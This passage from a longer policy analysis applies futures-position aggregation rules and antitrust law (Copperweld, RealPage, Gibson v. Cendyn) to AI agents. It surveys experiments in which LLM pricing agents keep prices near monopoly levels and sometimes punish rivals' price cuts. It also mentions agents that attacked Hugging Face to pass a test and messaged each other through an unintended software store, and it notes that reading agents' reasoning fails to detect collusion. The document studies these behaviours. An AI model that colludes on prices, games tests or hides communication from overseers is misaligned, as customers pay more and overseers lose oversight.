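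Marlow can remove Dunmore from the total by showing that the two companies trade independently. Neither company is allowed to know the other's trading decisions. They must use "separately developed and independent trading systems", keep their trading data apart under written procedures, and work in separate locations. They also cannot share employees who control trading or let a risk-management system pass one company's trades to the other's traders. If they meet these conditions, Marlow's total falls to 3,900.

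A person who holds or controls positions in several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must count a proportional share of each account's positions toward the limit, however small the person's stake and even if an independence exemption would otherwise apply. If Fenwick Fund copied Marlow's strategy, 8% of Fenwick's position, or 160 contracts, would count.

In practice, CFTC staff have suspended much of this. *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017) records fund managers' complaint that nobody had defined "substantially identical". The staff agreed not to recommend enforcement of that part of the rule unless someone wilfully used identical strategies to get around a limit. They also let traders claim an exemption and file a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asked for one.

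This relief now lasts until a new rule takes effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders do not submit the reports described in the regulation. The basic 10%, control and agreement tests still apply, but a lawmaker who copied the full regulation for AI agents would also copy parts that regulators have hardly used.

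Some companies prefer to be counted together. A majority-owned affiliate that qualifies for an exemption can choose to stay in its parent's total. The limits apply to net positions, so when companies are counted together, one company's bet on a falling price can offset another's bet on a rise. Companies that must add up their positions also count as one person when they seek an exemption for hedging, which means reducing a risk in their ordinary business. Regulators should expect firms to choose whichever treatment benefits them more, and should not let them switch between being counted together and being counted separately unless the facts change.

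### One firm's agents and a cloud customer's agents

Both bodies of law treat agents that one firm owns as a single unit. Under Copperweld's reasoning, a firm that runs 1,000 agents is no different from one that gives 100 agents to each of ten wholly owned subsidiaries. Under the futures rule, a trader would also have to add up the positions of all the agents.

But regulators would do harm if they applied antitrust law's concern with shared interests to agents. In American Needle, Stevens noted that people within one firm can occasionally conspire in the legal sense, if they act on interests separate from the firm's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test in a way that did not benefit OpenAI. If agents had to share their owner's interests to count as part of its group, they could fall outside the group by misbehaving. An AI regulator should therefore rely on the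 owner's power to direct and stop its agents, whether or not their goals match the owner's.

The futures rule's independence conditions are more useful because an inspector can check them. OpenAI's agents, for example, would have failed the condition on keeping data apart, because they shared a software store. But if a conglomerate's shipping and insurance companies built their agents separately, with no shared data or staff, a regulator could reasonably let the conglomerate count the two companies' agents separately against a limit meant to stop one decision-maker from becoming too powerful.

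Suppose a company rents computers and a model from a cloud provider to run 300 agents. The provider owns the machines and can close the account, but the customer chooses the tasks. Futures brokers have a similar relationship with their customers. A broker need not count a customer's account as its own if someone else directs the trading, the broker keeps only the control it needs for supervision, and trading decisions in the account are independent of those in the broker's other accounts. By analogy, all 300 agents would count as the customer's. If the customer divides them equally among three providers, each provider sees only 100, so the duty to report the total has to fall on the customer. The analogy would fail if a provider began assigning tasks to its customers' agents.

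Under the futures rule, ten companies that each run 100 agents would also count as one operator if they agreed to divide a list of targets among them. If they then formed a joint company to run all 1,000 agents, the right way to count them would depend on the purpose. They would still be ten companies that can conspire under American Needle, but for a limit on agents, the joint company would be one operator with 1,000.

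### Does a developer control its customers' agents?

Suppose 40 rival freight companies run their booking agents on one developer's model. The developer can stop all the agents by shutting the model off, or change how they behave by updating it. If the power to stop agents always established common control, the developer would count as controlling the agents of all 40 companies and of every other customer. For a popular model, that could mean millions of agents with nothing else in common.

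Copperweld seems at first to support this result, since a parent is in control even if it never uses its power. But Copperweld was also Regal's only shareholder, and Regal acted for its benefit. The developer earns a fee, while each freight company keeps what its own agents earn and loses business when a rival undercuts it. There are still 40 independent centres of decision-making. (If the companies let one program set their prices, they may have made an unlawful agreement, but that would not give them a common owner.)

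The 2017 CFTC letter helps distinguish having the power to control a company's trading from using it. The Commission had earlier suggested that an owner "able to" control a company should be aware of its trading. The staff accepted narrower wording proposed by an industry group, which let an owner seeking the exemption certify that it did not control the trading, without certifying that it was unable to. The relief would no longer apply if the owner later took control.

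That distinction applies to owners with a stake of at least 10%, who have a closer connection to a company than a software supplier has to a customer. If unused power is not enough to make such an owner responsible for the company's trades, it should not be enough for a developer either. The letter only states how staff would enforce the rule, so it is weak legal authority, but it shows that a regulator can apply the distinction.

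The power to shut off a model is therefore a poor test of who runs the agents. An electricity company can stop every factory in a town, but it does not decide what they make. The power to update a model comes closer to control, depending on how the developer uses it. A developer that issues a security fix changes all 40 companies' agents but does not choose their shipments. If an update makes the agents favour one port because the developer has a deal with it, the developer is directing part of all 40 businesses and should be responsible for that part. This should hold whether the developer retrains the model or adds hidden instructions.

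An accidental change is harder to classify. Suppose routine retraining accidentally makes all 40 companies' agents reject small shipments. The developer has not taken over the companies' decisions, but it may be the only party that can reverse the change everywhere. It should have to report and repair the fault. Each freight company should still be responsible for what it did after noticing the fault, especially if it could have gone back to an older version of the model. This approach doesn't work if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, because it can't update or shut off copies on other people's machines.

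For most purposes, then, each freight company's agents should count as that company's own, and the developer should count as controlling them only where it steers what they do. If the worry is that too much of the freight industry depends on one model, a rule based on size and connection, like those for systemically important banks, would fit better.

Regulators would also be wrong to add up agents just because they behave alike. The futures rule on identical strategies applies only when one person holds or controls the positions, and even then it proved too vague for the CFTC's staff to enforce fully. Such a rule would be even vaguer for agents, because two copies of a model can behave very differently with different instructions, and two different models can make the same choices. The exception for wilful evasion is the part worth copying. If a freight company gave 1,000 copies of its agent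 to ten shell companies to stay under a limit, a regulator should count all 1,000 as the freight company's, regardless of who owned the shell companies on paper.

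## Rivals using the same software: RealPage and Gibson v. Cendyn

Forty freight companies that rent one developer's AI model are still separate sellers, and they break US antitrust law if they agree on prices. When rivals let the same program recommend their prices, it can be hard to tell whether they have agreed. Renters, hotel guests and the federal government have sued over such programs, and two appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same hotel software.

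### Why the law requires an agreement

Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, explains that the words "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" in Section 1 of the Sherman Act each require an agreement. High prices alone do not violate Section 1. Suppose a town has three hotels. Each can see the others' rates online, and each keeps its own rate high because it expects the others to match any cut. This is tacit collusion, and guests may pay as much as they would to a cartel even though the hotels have made no agreement. It is also hard to see what a court could order the hotels to do, since they are not discussing prices and it could hardly forbid them to look at each other's websites.

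Conspirators rarely leave written proof, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs must show that the rivals behaved alike and that "plus factors" point to an agreement. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between rivals. In a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the sellers are watching each other, which is legal.

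Rivals can also agree through an intermediary. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the hub is a supplier, customer or agent that deals separately with each rival, and the rivals are the spokes. The agreement that links the rivals to each other is the "rim". If there is a rim, the arrangement is price fixing, which is illegal per se, meaning that nobody has to prove harm. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts with the hub, and courts usually weigh their harms against their benefits under the "rule of reason". Hovenkamp would require only that each seller promise the hub to charge the hub's recommended price, even if the sellers promise each other nothing. In practice, the two views differ most when a seller doesn't know who else uses the hub.

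Software makes a good hub because the calculation is easy. As Hovenkamp notes, finding a cartel's best price takes only the cost of serving one more customer, $c$, and the elasticity of demand, $e$, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. With a constant cost and an elasticity above 1, the most profitable price is

$$p = \frac{c\,e}{e-1}$$

Suppose a room costs $60 a night to service. If one hotel raises its price alone, many guests will switch to another hotel, so $e$ might be 6 and the best price $72. If all the hotels raise their prices together, guests have fewer alternatives, so $e$ might be 2 and the best price $120. Both prices come from the same formula, applied first to one hotel and then to all the hotels as a single seller.

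### From a human cartel to programs that learn

*AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes four scenarios for algorithmic collusion, taken from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the simplest, people make a cartel agreement and use software to carry it out. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and set their pricing software accordingly. The software made no legal difference, because the sellers had already agreed.

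In the hub-and-spoke scenario, rivals pass private information through a shared program, which may also recommend their prices. In the "predictable agent" scenario, each firm has its own program, but the programs follow price rises and punish price cuts so reliably that no firm gains by cutting its price. In the last scenario, firms tell advanced AI systems to maximise profit, and the systems learn to keep prices high without any human intending it, as some systems have done in laboratory experiments.

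US law handles the poster sellers easily and can reach a hub if the competitors using it have agreed with one another. It has much more trouble with predictable agents and with systems that learn, because there may be no agreement. In Britain, the CMA can investigate a whole market and may be able to order remedies without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

### How RealPage's software set rents

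RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on rents for their empty apartments. The U.S. Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software relied on private information shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts and aligned landlords' prices. RealPage also hosted meetings at which rival property managers shared sensitive information.

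The law firm Steptoe quotes the government's theory that each landlord who shared data "explicitly or implicitly" understood that the others were doing the same and that they all benefited. Under this theory, that understanding was the rim, the agreement connecting the competitors, so the government did not need evidence that any landlord had contacted another directly.

The weak point is that landlords could refuse the recommendations, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Steptoe notes that the government conceded they rejected the recommended rent on new leases more often than not. Hovenkamp says the landlords agreed to charge what the software recommended, but in the court ruling he quotes, they agreed only to set prices "based on a pool" of their competitors' data, which is an agreement on a method rather than a price. A rejected recommendation can still do harm, since a landlord who would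 have asked $1,900 may settle on $1,950 after the software suggests $2,000, but it is weaker evidence that the landlords had promised each other anything. In the renters' own class action, the judge dismissed the per se claims and let the case continue under the rule of reason.

### What the settlements changed

RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the proposal has different rules for live pricing and for training. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may still train its models on private data from many landlords, but the data must be at least 12 months old, because most leases last a year. The Justice Department adds that the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state.

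RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents. The software can apply its recommendations automatically only if a landlord chooses that setting, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. RealPage must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against the landlords. RealPage pays no penalty, and the settlement contains no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*.

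These terms stop landlords from seeing each other's current position through the software, but they don't erase what a model has learned. If years of pooled data show that rents can rise 5% before tenants leave, that information may still be useful a year later. The 12-month delay also works better for apartments than for other markets. A year-old hotel price, for example, could still show what rivals charge on the same holiday weekend.

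Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest landlords in late 2022. A court approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). No trial decided whether the landlords had agreed with one another, which would have formed the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

RealPage is also a poor example of collusion by software alone. In July 2026 the government settled with the property manager Willow Bridge. Hovenkamp reports that the government alleged Willow Bridge and other landlords had talked to each other about rents, pricing strategies and the settings of RealPage's software. Those conversations would make the case much closer to an old-fashioned cartel, and AI agents that never talk to each other would leave no such evidence.

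### One hotel program, two results

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotel operators and Cendyn, which sold them pricing software. They claimed that the hotels had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy and that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, raised prices. A district court dismissed both claims. The guests dropped the hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the other in August 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the judges saw the licences as ordinary sales contracts that left each hotel free to set its own prices. Buying the same software was not enough to make the hotels liable, even if prices later rose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

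Guests of six Atlantic City casino-hotels sued over the same Cendyn software. A district judge dismissed their case too, because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and kept the final say over prices. The judge also read the complaint as not accusing them of pooling data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026, becoming the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward.

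The guests alleged that the software constantly collected each hotel's private prices and occupancy, combined them with rivals' data, and sent back new rates several times a day. The hotels accepted about 90% of these rates. Only certain staff could override a rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often they did. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". As for the 14 years, the judges replied that it didn't matter when each hotel had bought the software, because the alleged conspiracy lay in the hotels' continued use of it.

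The judges also relied on prices. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble, so the judges expected at least one hotel to cut its rates. They wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

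There are other explanations. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which could account for much of the 25%. The opinion's footnotes show that gambling fell from about 72% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, so the hotels may have had less reason to offer cheap rooms, although higher room rates could have caused part of that shift. Hard Rock, one of the six, had no clear trend in its prices and mostly rising occupancy while it used the software. But the guests only had to show that collusion was plausible. They will need much better evidence to win.

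Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals courts conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Supreme Court may have to intervene. Arnold & Porter think the decisions are mostly consistent, which seems right because the Las Vegas guests had stopped trying to prove that the hotels agreed with one another, and the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information.

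| | RealPage | Las Vegas hotels | Atlantic City hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software pool rivals' private data? | Alleged | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Did each firm know its rivals were doing the same? | Alleged | Claim dropped on appeal | Alleged |
| Was there pressure to follow recommendations? | Some features limited rent cuts, but landlords often refused | Hotels did not have to accept | Overrides were difficult, and hotels accepted about 90% |
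| Result | Settlements | Dismissed | Case continues |

Pooled data seems to have mattered most, but pooling becomes an agreement only if the competitors know about it. A hotel that doesn't know its rivals' bookings affect its recommended price has not agreed to share anything. Pressure matters less, at least to the government. In a 2025 filing that Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* quotes, the government argued that joint use of an algorithm can be illegal per se even if competitors "do not always use the algorithm in the same way".

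Courts have so far decided the hotel cases on the plaintiffs' written allegations, before examining how the software works. A regulator with access to a test copy could enter a false price for one hotel and see whether the software's recommendation for another hotel changed.

### Is it just a spreadsheet?

The Atlantic City hotels say there is no problem with businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported them in court, asked whether gas stations would break the law by using Excel with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but answered that a spreadsheet does not collect rivals' private data and turn it into prices. Based on the guests' allegations about how Cendyn's software worked, the court described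 it as "a single decision-maker or hub".

Some economists doubt that better software helps cartels. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, whom the judges cite, found that more accurate demand forecasts can make collusion harder, because a firm that knows next weekend will be busy has more to gain from undercutting its rivals then. This is a good reason not to ban pricing software in general. It is less reassuring about a hub that also lets rivals spot price cuts at once, because a firm gains little from a cut that others match within minutes.

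Hovenkamp adds that sharing information often helps markets, as when exchanges publish commodity prices. Buyers and sellers can both read those prices, but renters could not see the data in RealPage's pool, so it helped only landlords.

### The government's view in 2026

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, called the rim the "hinge" of these cases in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. In his view, competitors could face criminal charges if they took part knowing that their private data would help set each other's prices, whether the hub is a spreadsheet or a large language model. He cited the dismissal of the Atlantic City case as an example of a missing rim. The Third Circuit has since reversed that dismissal, but it also looked for a rim, so his basic point that these cases depend on one still holds.

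Glad also considered what happens when people leave pricing to an AI agent, or when the agent coordinates with other firms' agents. He argues that "intent travels with the human decision" to contribute to the system and rely on it. This argument works when an executive sends an agent to do what the executive could not legally do in person, but it gives prosecutors little to use against a manager who told an agent to maximise profit and never imagined it would coordinate with anyone.

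He suggested that an ordinary language model could become a hub, since most AI providers train on users' inputs by default and competing users may know this. This is unlikely to hold in general, because figures that one company typed into a chatbot months ago would be hard for a rival to extract and would often be out of date. The government let RealPage keep training on landlords' data once the data was a year old. The danger is much greater if a developer builds a pricing model for one industry and retrains it every week on its customers' records.

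### State laws that ask for less

California has amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to ban the use or distribution of a common pricing algorithm by anyone who "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price". The definition of such an algorithm covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, private or not. The amendment also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

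Hovenkamp believes this law would have changed the result in Gibson. The coercion clause alone probably would not have, since nobody alleged that the Las Vegas hotels had to accept Cendyn's prices. The clause suits software that takes the pricing decision away from the seller. One case under the new law concerns fuel-pricing software that draws on rival gas stations' data and can change pump prices by itself.

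New York's 2025 housing law goes further, restricting landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data, even if the data is public. RealPage challenged the law as a violation of free speech. In autumn 2026 a federal court blocked part of it on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports. A law limited to rivals' private data should be easier to defend, because it restricts an exchange between competitors and leaves companies free to give advice based on public data.

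### Agents that share a model but no data

Suppose each of the 40 freight companies gives its own instructions and financial records to a copy of the same model, and no information passes between the copies. The companies have then made no agreement under any of these cases. The Ninth Circuit would treat these as 40 ordinary purchases, and even RealPage's settlement lets software set prices using a customer's own data and public information. This is the right starting point, because agents trained on the same data may think alike without any agreement, just as managers who went to the same business school may.

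However, agents' data is harder to keep separate than two spreadsheets. A developer might retrain the model on recent customer records, or an agent that works for two rivals might remember one's rates while negotiating for the other. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages through a software store that nobody had intended for that use. Private data can then move between rivals without their knowledge, so there is no agreement, but customers may still pay more.

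British guidance is stricter about what firms should know. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it. A firm that is liable only for what it actually knows has a good reason not to ask what data the software uses. An AI regulator should therefore require the developer to keep rivals' data separate, without having to prove that the customers agreed to anything.

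Shared instructions can weaken price competition even when the data stays separate. If the developer told every copy of the freight agent to avoid price wars, it would be like telling each hotel's software in the hotel example to calculate its price as if all the hotels would move together, and so to charge $120 instead of $72. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* in the Atlantic City case argues that plaintiffs need not show pooled data, because what matters is whether competitors centralised their decisions. That argument is convincing here because, although the freight companies could override their agents, few people will check the prices if an agent quotes 500 a day. RealPage's settlement also treats features that align prices as a problem separate from data.

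A shared model could help a company guess its rivals' prices. If a freight company knows that a competitor uses the same model, it can ask its own copy what price to charge in the competitor's place. It would still have to guess the competitor's costs and instructions, but it might get some of the benefit of shared data without receiving any of the competitor's data. US law would probably treat this like three hotels watching each other's websites, unless the companies had agreed to use the same model for that purpose.

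If the agents do coordinate prices unlawfully, RealPage's settlement is a reasonable model for the remedy. It cuts off the private data and removes the features that aligned prices, but lets each landlord keep using the software as a separate seller. A regulator that tests the 40 freight agents together should likewise state that it is treating them as one system only for the test. Otherwise the companies might cite its decision as a defence to a price-fixing charge, because under *Copperweld* a single actor cannot conspire with itself.

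## Coordination without agreement: experiments with AI pricing agents

The 40 freight companies could end up charging more than they would if they competed, even if they shared no data and made no agreement. To test whether pricing agents do this, economists and computer scientists have let them compete in simulated markets. The agents often keep prices high. The reason is much harder to determine, and it matters for whether to treat the agents as a single system.

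### The standard experiment

In the standard experiment, each of two sellers uses a separate agent to set its price. In every round, both agents choose prices simultaneously, a formula determines how many customers each seller gets, and the agents see the results before choosing again. The agents cannot message each other. The researchers compare the prices the agents settle on with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both sellers would charge.

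Most of the experiments use the same market. Each product costs $1 to supply, and the share of customers who buy from the first seller at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. In this market, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. With 1,000 potential customers per round, two sellers, A and B, would earn the following.

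| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both charge $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

A's most profitable price cut earns it an extra $73 for one round. If B retaliates in the next round and both charge $1.47, A earns $222 that round instead of $337, a loss of $115. One round of retaliation is therefore enough to make the cut unprofitable, as long as A gives enough weight to the next round's profit.

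How much A must care depends on how long the retaliation lasts. Let $\delta$ be the value A puts today on a dollar of the next round's profit. If B would retaliate forever, A does better by keeping its price high when

$$\frac{337}{1-\delta} \ge 410 + \frac{222\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{410-337}{410-222} \approx 0.39$$

Researchers often set $\delta$ at 0.95, which is more than enough. An agent with a $\delta$ of zero would always cut.

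If the threat works, however, A never cuts its price and B never retaliates. The price record then shows both sellers charging $1.92 every round, just as it would if neither agent had ever considered a cut. This high price is a coordinated outcome, but it doesn't show whether the agents have a coordinating strategy, meaning a way of responding to the other seller that makes price cuts unprofitable. To find such a strategy, a researcher has to know what would happen after a cut.

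### From trial and error to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which pricing programs learned both to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of recent prices. Each program usually chose the best price in its table but sometimes tried one at random. Pairs of these programs earned profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs with no memory of past prices, which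 cannot retaliate, priced close to the competitive level.

The practical threat was less clear, because a typical pair needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. The result also depends on the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near cost.

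Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds at a time. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, showed it up to 100 past rounds and let it leave notes for itself. In one version of the instructions, they warned against actions that undermine profitability. In another, they pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs each, prices were above the competitive level under both versions, and profits were close to the monopoly level under the first. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

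Results with other models vary widely. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, and prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first instructions but only 29% with the second. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in about 99% or more of rounds, while Llama-3.1 8B priced below cost most of the time under one set of instructions. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude come from only three to five runs per condition.

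To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average, on a product that cost $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. This is good evidence that the agents keep prices high partly to avoid a price war, but it does not show that the other agent would start one.

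### More sellers and mismatched agents

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how easily the effect breaks down. They ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ten times in each condition, for up to 1,000 rounds. Groups of two patient agents settled at $1.80 and groups of three at $2.00. Groups of four took much longer to settle, at $1.63, and groups of five never settled.

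| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise over that price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The reported percentages make larger groups look more competitive than they were. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. The fourth column gives the lower prices calculated from the paper's own demand formula. Against those, four sellers overcharged by about as much as two, and three reached the full monopoly price for a market of three. A fifth seller kept prices from settling, but they were still about 15% too high, even measured by the average of the lowest price in the last round.

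Differences between agents lowered prices more. When a patient agent was paired with one instructed to consider only the current round, prices settled 10% above the competitive level. They settled 7% above it when both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled, ending 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it had not. A difference in model size had little effect because a 14-billion-parameter model followed the lead of a 32-billion-parameter one, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

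High prices were less fragile with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Mismatched pairs of agents still charged 36% or 42% more than the competitive price. Two patient agents charged 57% more, or $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each seller would earn about $239 per 1,000 customers at that price, only slightly more than the $222 from competing. Since customers would pay far more for so little gain to the sellers, the price looks more like a mistake than the result of a successful cartel.

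### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for the strategy directly. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Even a seller that maximizes only its current profit will partly follow a cut, lowering its own price by about 29 to 44 cents for each dollar. They therefore look for a larger response, and also check whether the cut loses money.

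A small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained against different rivals and then paired with a copy of itself. Against a rival that always copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. Two such agents earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but when one was made to cut its price, the other did not respond and the cut was profitable. Each agent had kept its price high as if the other would punish a cut, though neither would have done so. Training against a rival that kept undercutting taught the model to match price cuts. Two of these agents earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, but a 10% cut lost money because the other agent matched it in full.

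The enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. But the two pairs charged nearly identical prices, so a regulator with only the price records could not have told one pair from the other.

Among nine language models not specially trained in pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several of the others seemed to base their prices on the raw numbers they were shown. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a rational seller, six of seven agents priced differently relative to the benchmarks.

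Tran and Yu's results also weaken one argument in the earlier GPT-4 work. Fish and colleagues had found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only the current round, which had no reason to punish anyone. They did not test GPT-4, so the agents in the earlier study may still have been punishing each other.

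Reading what agents write also does not establish whether they are colluding. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses without ever retaliating. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring written reasoning cannot detect collusion between pricing agents. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, it said no, though the same model had kept prices high in their experiments.

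### Choosing a remedy

Two agents that both charge $1.92 may be enforcing a cartel by punishing each other's price cuts, they may each have reasoned that price cuts are unwise, or they may be bad at pricing. Only the first case gives a strong reason to treat them as a single system, because the punishment exists only in how one agent responds to the other. A regulator would have to test the agents together, and could then try to stop one agent's price cut from triggering the other's punishment.

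One way is to make agents wait before reacting to a rival's price. In the example above, if B had to wait two rounds, A would gain $73 twice, and one round of retaliation would no longer cancel that out. But if B would retaliate forever, the wait would have to be about 19 rounds with $\delta$ at 0.95. A delay therefore works much better against brief punishments than long ones.

A regulator may not need to control every agent. Deshpande and Jacobson's *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that language models pushed prices to as much as twice the competitive level in simulated markets where firms choose how much to produce. Prices became competitive again when only the few largest firms were required to choose the most profitable output given the other firms' latest output. This rule is easy to impose in a simulation with a known formula, but in a real market the regulator would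 have to estimate the most profitable output, and the firm would have an incentive to dispute the estimate.

If the agents merely reason alike, nobody will punish a seller that charges less, so a new competitor can bring prices down. Garra compared three remedies and found that adding another active seller worked best. Charging agents for the expected damages from high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, while a warning in the instructions only reduced the overcharge. The regulator could also have each agent's instructions changed separately, so it need not hold the sellers jointly responsible.

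Bad pricing gives regulators even less reason to treat the agents as a single system. Testing one agent alone can reveal that it sets a silly price when someone changes the currency, and its owner has a good reason to fix that. A fix can overshoot, though. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, pairs of patient agents dropped their prices to about $1.04. At that price they would earn roughly a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep using them.

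Regulators should therefore run the forced price cut test before deciding whether to treat pricing agents as one system. The test requires working copies of the agents and a realistic copy of their market, so regulators would need the power to demand both. Even proof that the agents punish price cuts would not establish the agreement that US antitrust law requires, so any order based on the test would need a separate legal basis.

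### Does a shared model make coordination likelier?

A shared model probably contributes to high prices, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the sellers used different pricing agents. Bichler and colleagues got opposite results from the same broad class of models in the same market. Prices stayed high when agents saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose one price each round, but ended up near cost when agents worked from a summary of their own results and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds.

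The biggest changes came from hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history. When agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they saw only summaries and not the rival's prices. Regulators would therefore learn more from asking what each agent can see than from counting how many sellers rent the same model. Hiding prices is rarely a practical remedy, however, because shops have to show them to customers.

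Shared instructions are more worrying, especially if software writes them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had one language model read the records of two competing agents and repeatedly rewrite the instructions they shared. Total profits did not rise significantly over three rounds of rewriting, but prices became steadier, each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, and the new behavior carried over to markets the agents had not seen.

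A developer could do the same by accident if it automatically tuned one set of instructions to raise the profits of all 40 freight companies. The instructions might come to discourage price cuts even though no one wrote that rule. A regulator should therefore test the developer's tuning process as a single system.

### How far these markets resemble real ones

The simulated markets are very simple, and most have two sellers with one product each, constant costs and steady demand. Real sellers face shortages, new competitors and staff who override the software, and these should usually make coordination harder. But real agents may also be able to talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models colluded by communicating with each other.

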